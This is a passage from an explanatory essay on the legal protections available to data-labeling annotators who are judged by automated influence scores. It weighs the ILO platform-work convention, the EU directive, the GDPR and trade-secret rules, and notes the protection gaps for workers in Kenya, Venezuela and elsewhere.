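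Some employers objected that the ILO should not regulate software at all. *ILO adopts convention governing platform workers*, by the employer-side law firm Littler, describes the provisions on automated management as heavily contested, partly because they arguably go beyond labor standards into technology. But a company that uses a score to decide who gets work is using it in place of a supervisor, whose decisions labor law has long regulated.

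Human review also costs money. Suppose a reviewer earning $50 an hour rereads 30 random labels for each of the 65 flagged annotators, at five minutes a label. Each review would take two and a half hours and cost $125. The total would be about $8,100, or about $8 for each of the vendor's 1,000 annotators. A large vendor could afford this, but it would be harder for a small one whose annotators stay only a few days. The client could lower the cost by using a more accurate test, which would flag fewer people by mistake.

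Trade secrets are a more serious problem, because a full explanation of an influence score would involve the client's model and its validation set, and annotators who saw that set could tailor their labels to it. In a 2025 case about credit scoring, the Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain the procedure it actually applied in terms the person can understand. Handing over a formula is neither required nor enough. If the explanation would reveal a trade secret, the company must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Worker 4417 could therefore learn which of her labels counted against her and why, while only the regulator saw the validation pairs.

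Vendors also worry that explaining how they detect fraud will help people evade detection. This is a reasonable concern with account rental, since a warning could give a seller time to move to new accounts. But vendors also make mistakes. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those, or roughly one respondent in seven, were later cleared. The survey relied on self-reports and did not focus on data work. Still, it supports a compromise that lets vendors suspend an account immediately if they have real evidence of fraud, but requires them to have a person review the case within days and to pay for honest work.

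The hardest objection is that vendors will move the work to other countries. A delivery company cannot serve Paris from Nairobi, but a vendor can reassign many labeling tasks to people in another country within hours. The Platform Work Directive applies where the work is done, so a vendor can avoid it by hiring fewer people in the EU. Tasks that require knowledge of French law or Dutch slang are harder to move. A widely ratified convention would reduce the advantage of moving, which is one argument for a global standard, even one weaker than the directive. Rules that applied to clients wherever their annotators lived would reduce that advantage further.

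### What remains open outside the EU

If worker 4417 lived in Nairobi, the directive would not cover her. She could use the GDPR only if the vendor processed her data in connection with a European office, and she might need the kind of legal help the five moderators had. Under Kenyan law, she could ask for a new decision, but the vendor would not have to consult her colleagues before introducing the score. If Kenya ratified the convention, she would gain a right to a written explanation.

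An ordinary employee of an outsourcing firm might not have even the convention's protections. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* points out that the convention covers platform work, although automated management poses risks in other work too. Employees can use national dismissal law, but a worker like the one at Sama whose contract the firm extended by a single week can lose her job without being dismissed, because the firm can simply let the contract expire.

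Data workers in Venezuela have even fewer options. The country has no comprehensive data protection law, although its constitution gives people the right to access data about themselves. A claim against a foreign platform could also cost far more than the few dollars a banned worker lost.

Another gap in the laws is that the directive and the convention place their duties on the platform, while the client produces the influence scores. A vendor that receives only a number cannot explain it. The SCHUFA ruling might make a client answerable in Europe, but an annotator elsewhere would generally have to rely on the vendor's contract requiring the client to provide reasons.

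Rights against unfair individual decisions would not have helped Scale AI's workers in Kenya and Nigeria when the company left. They needed notice and their final pay, neither of which they received, according to Tighanimine and colleagues.
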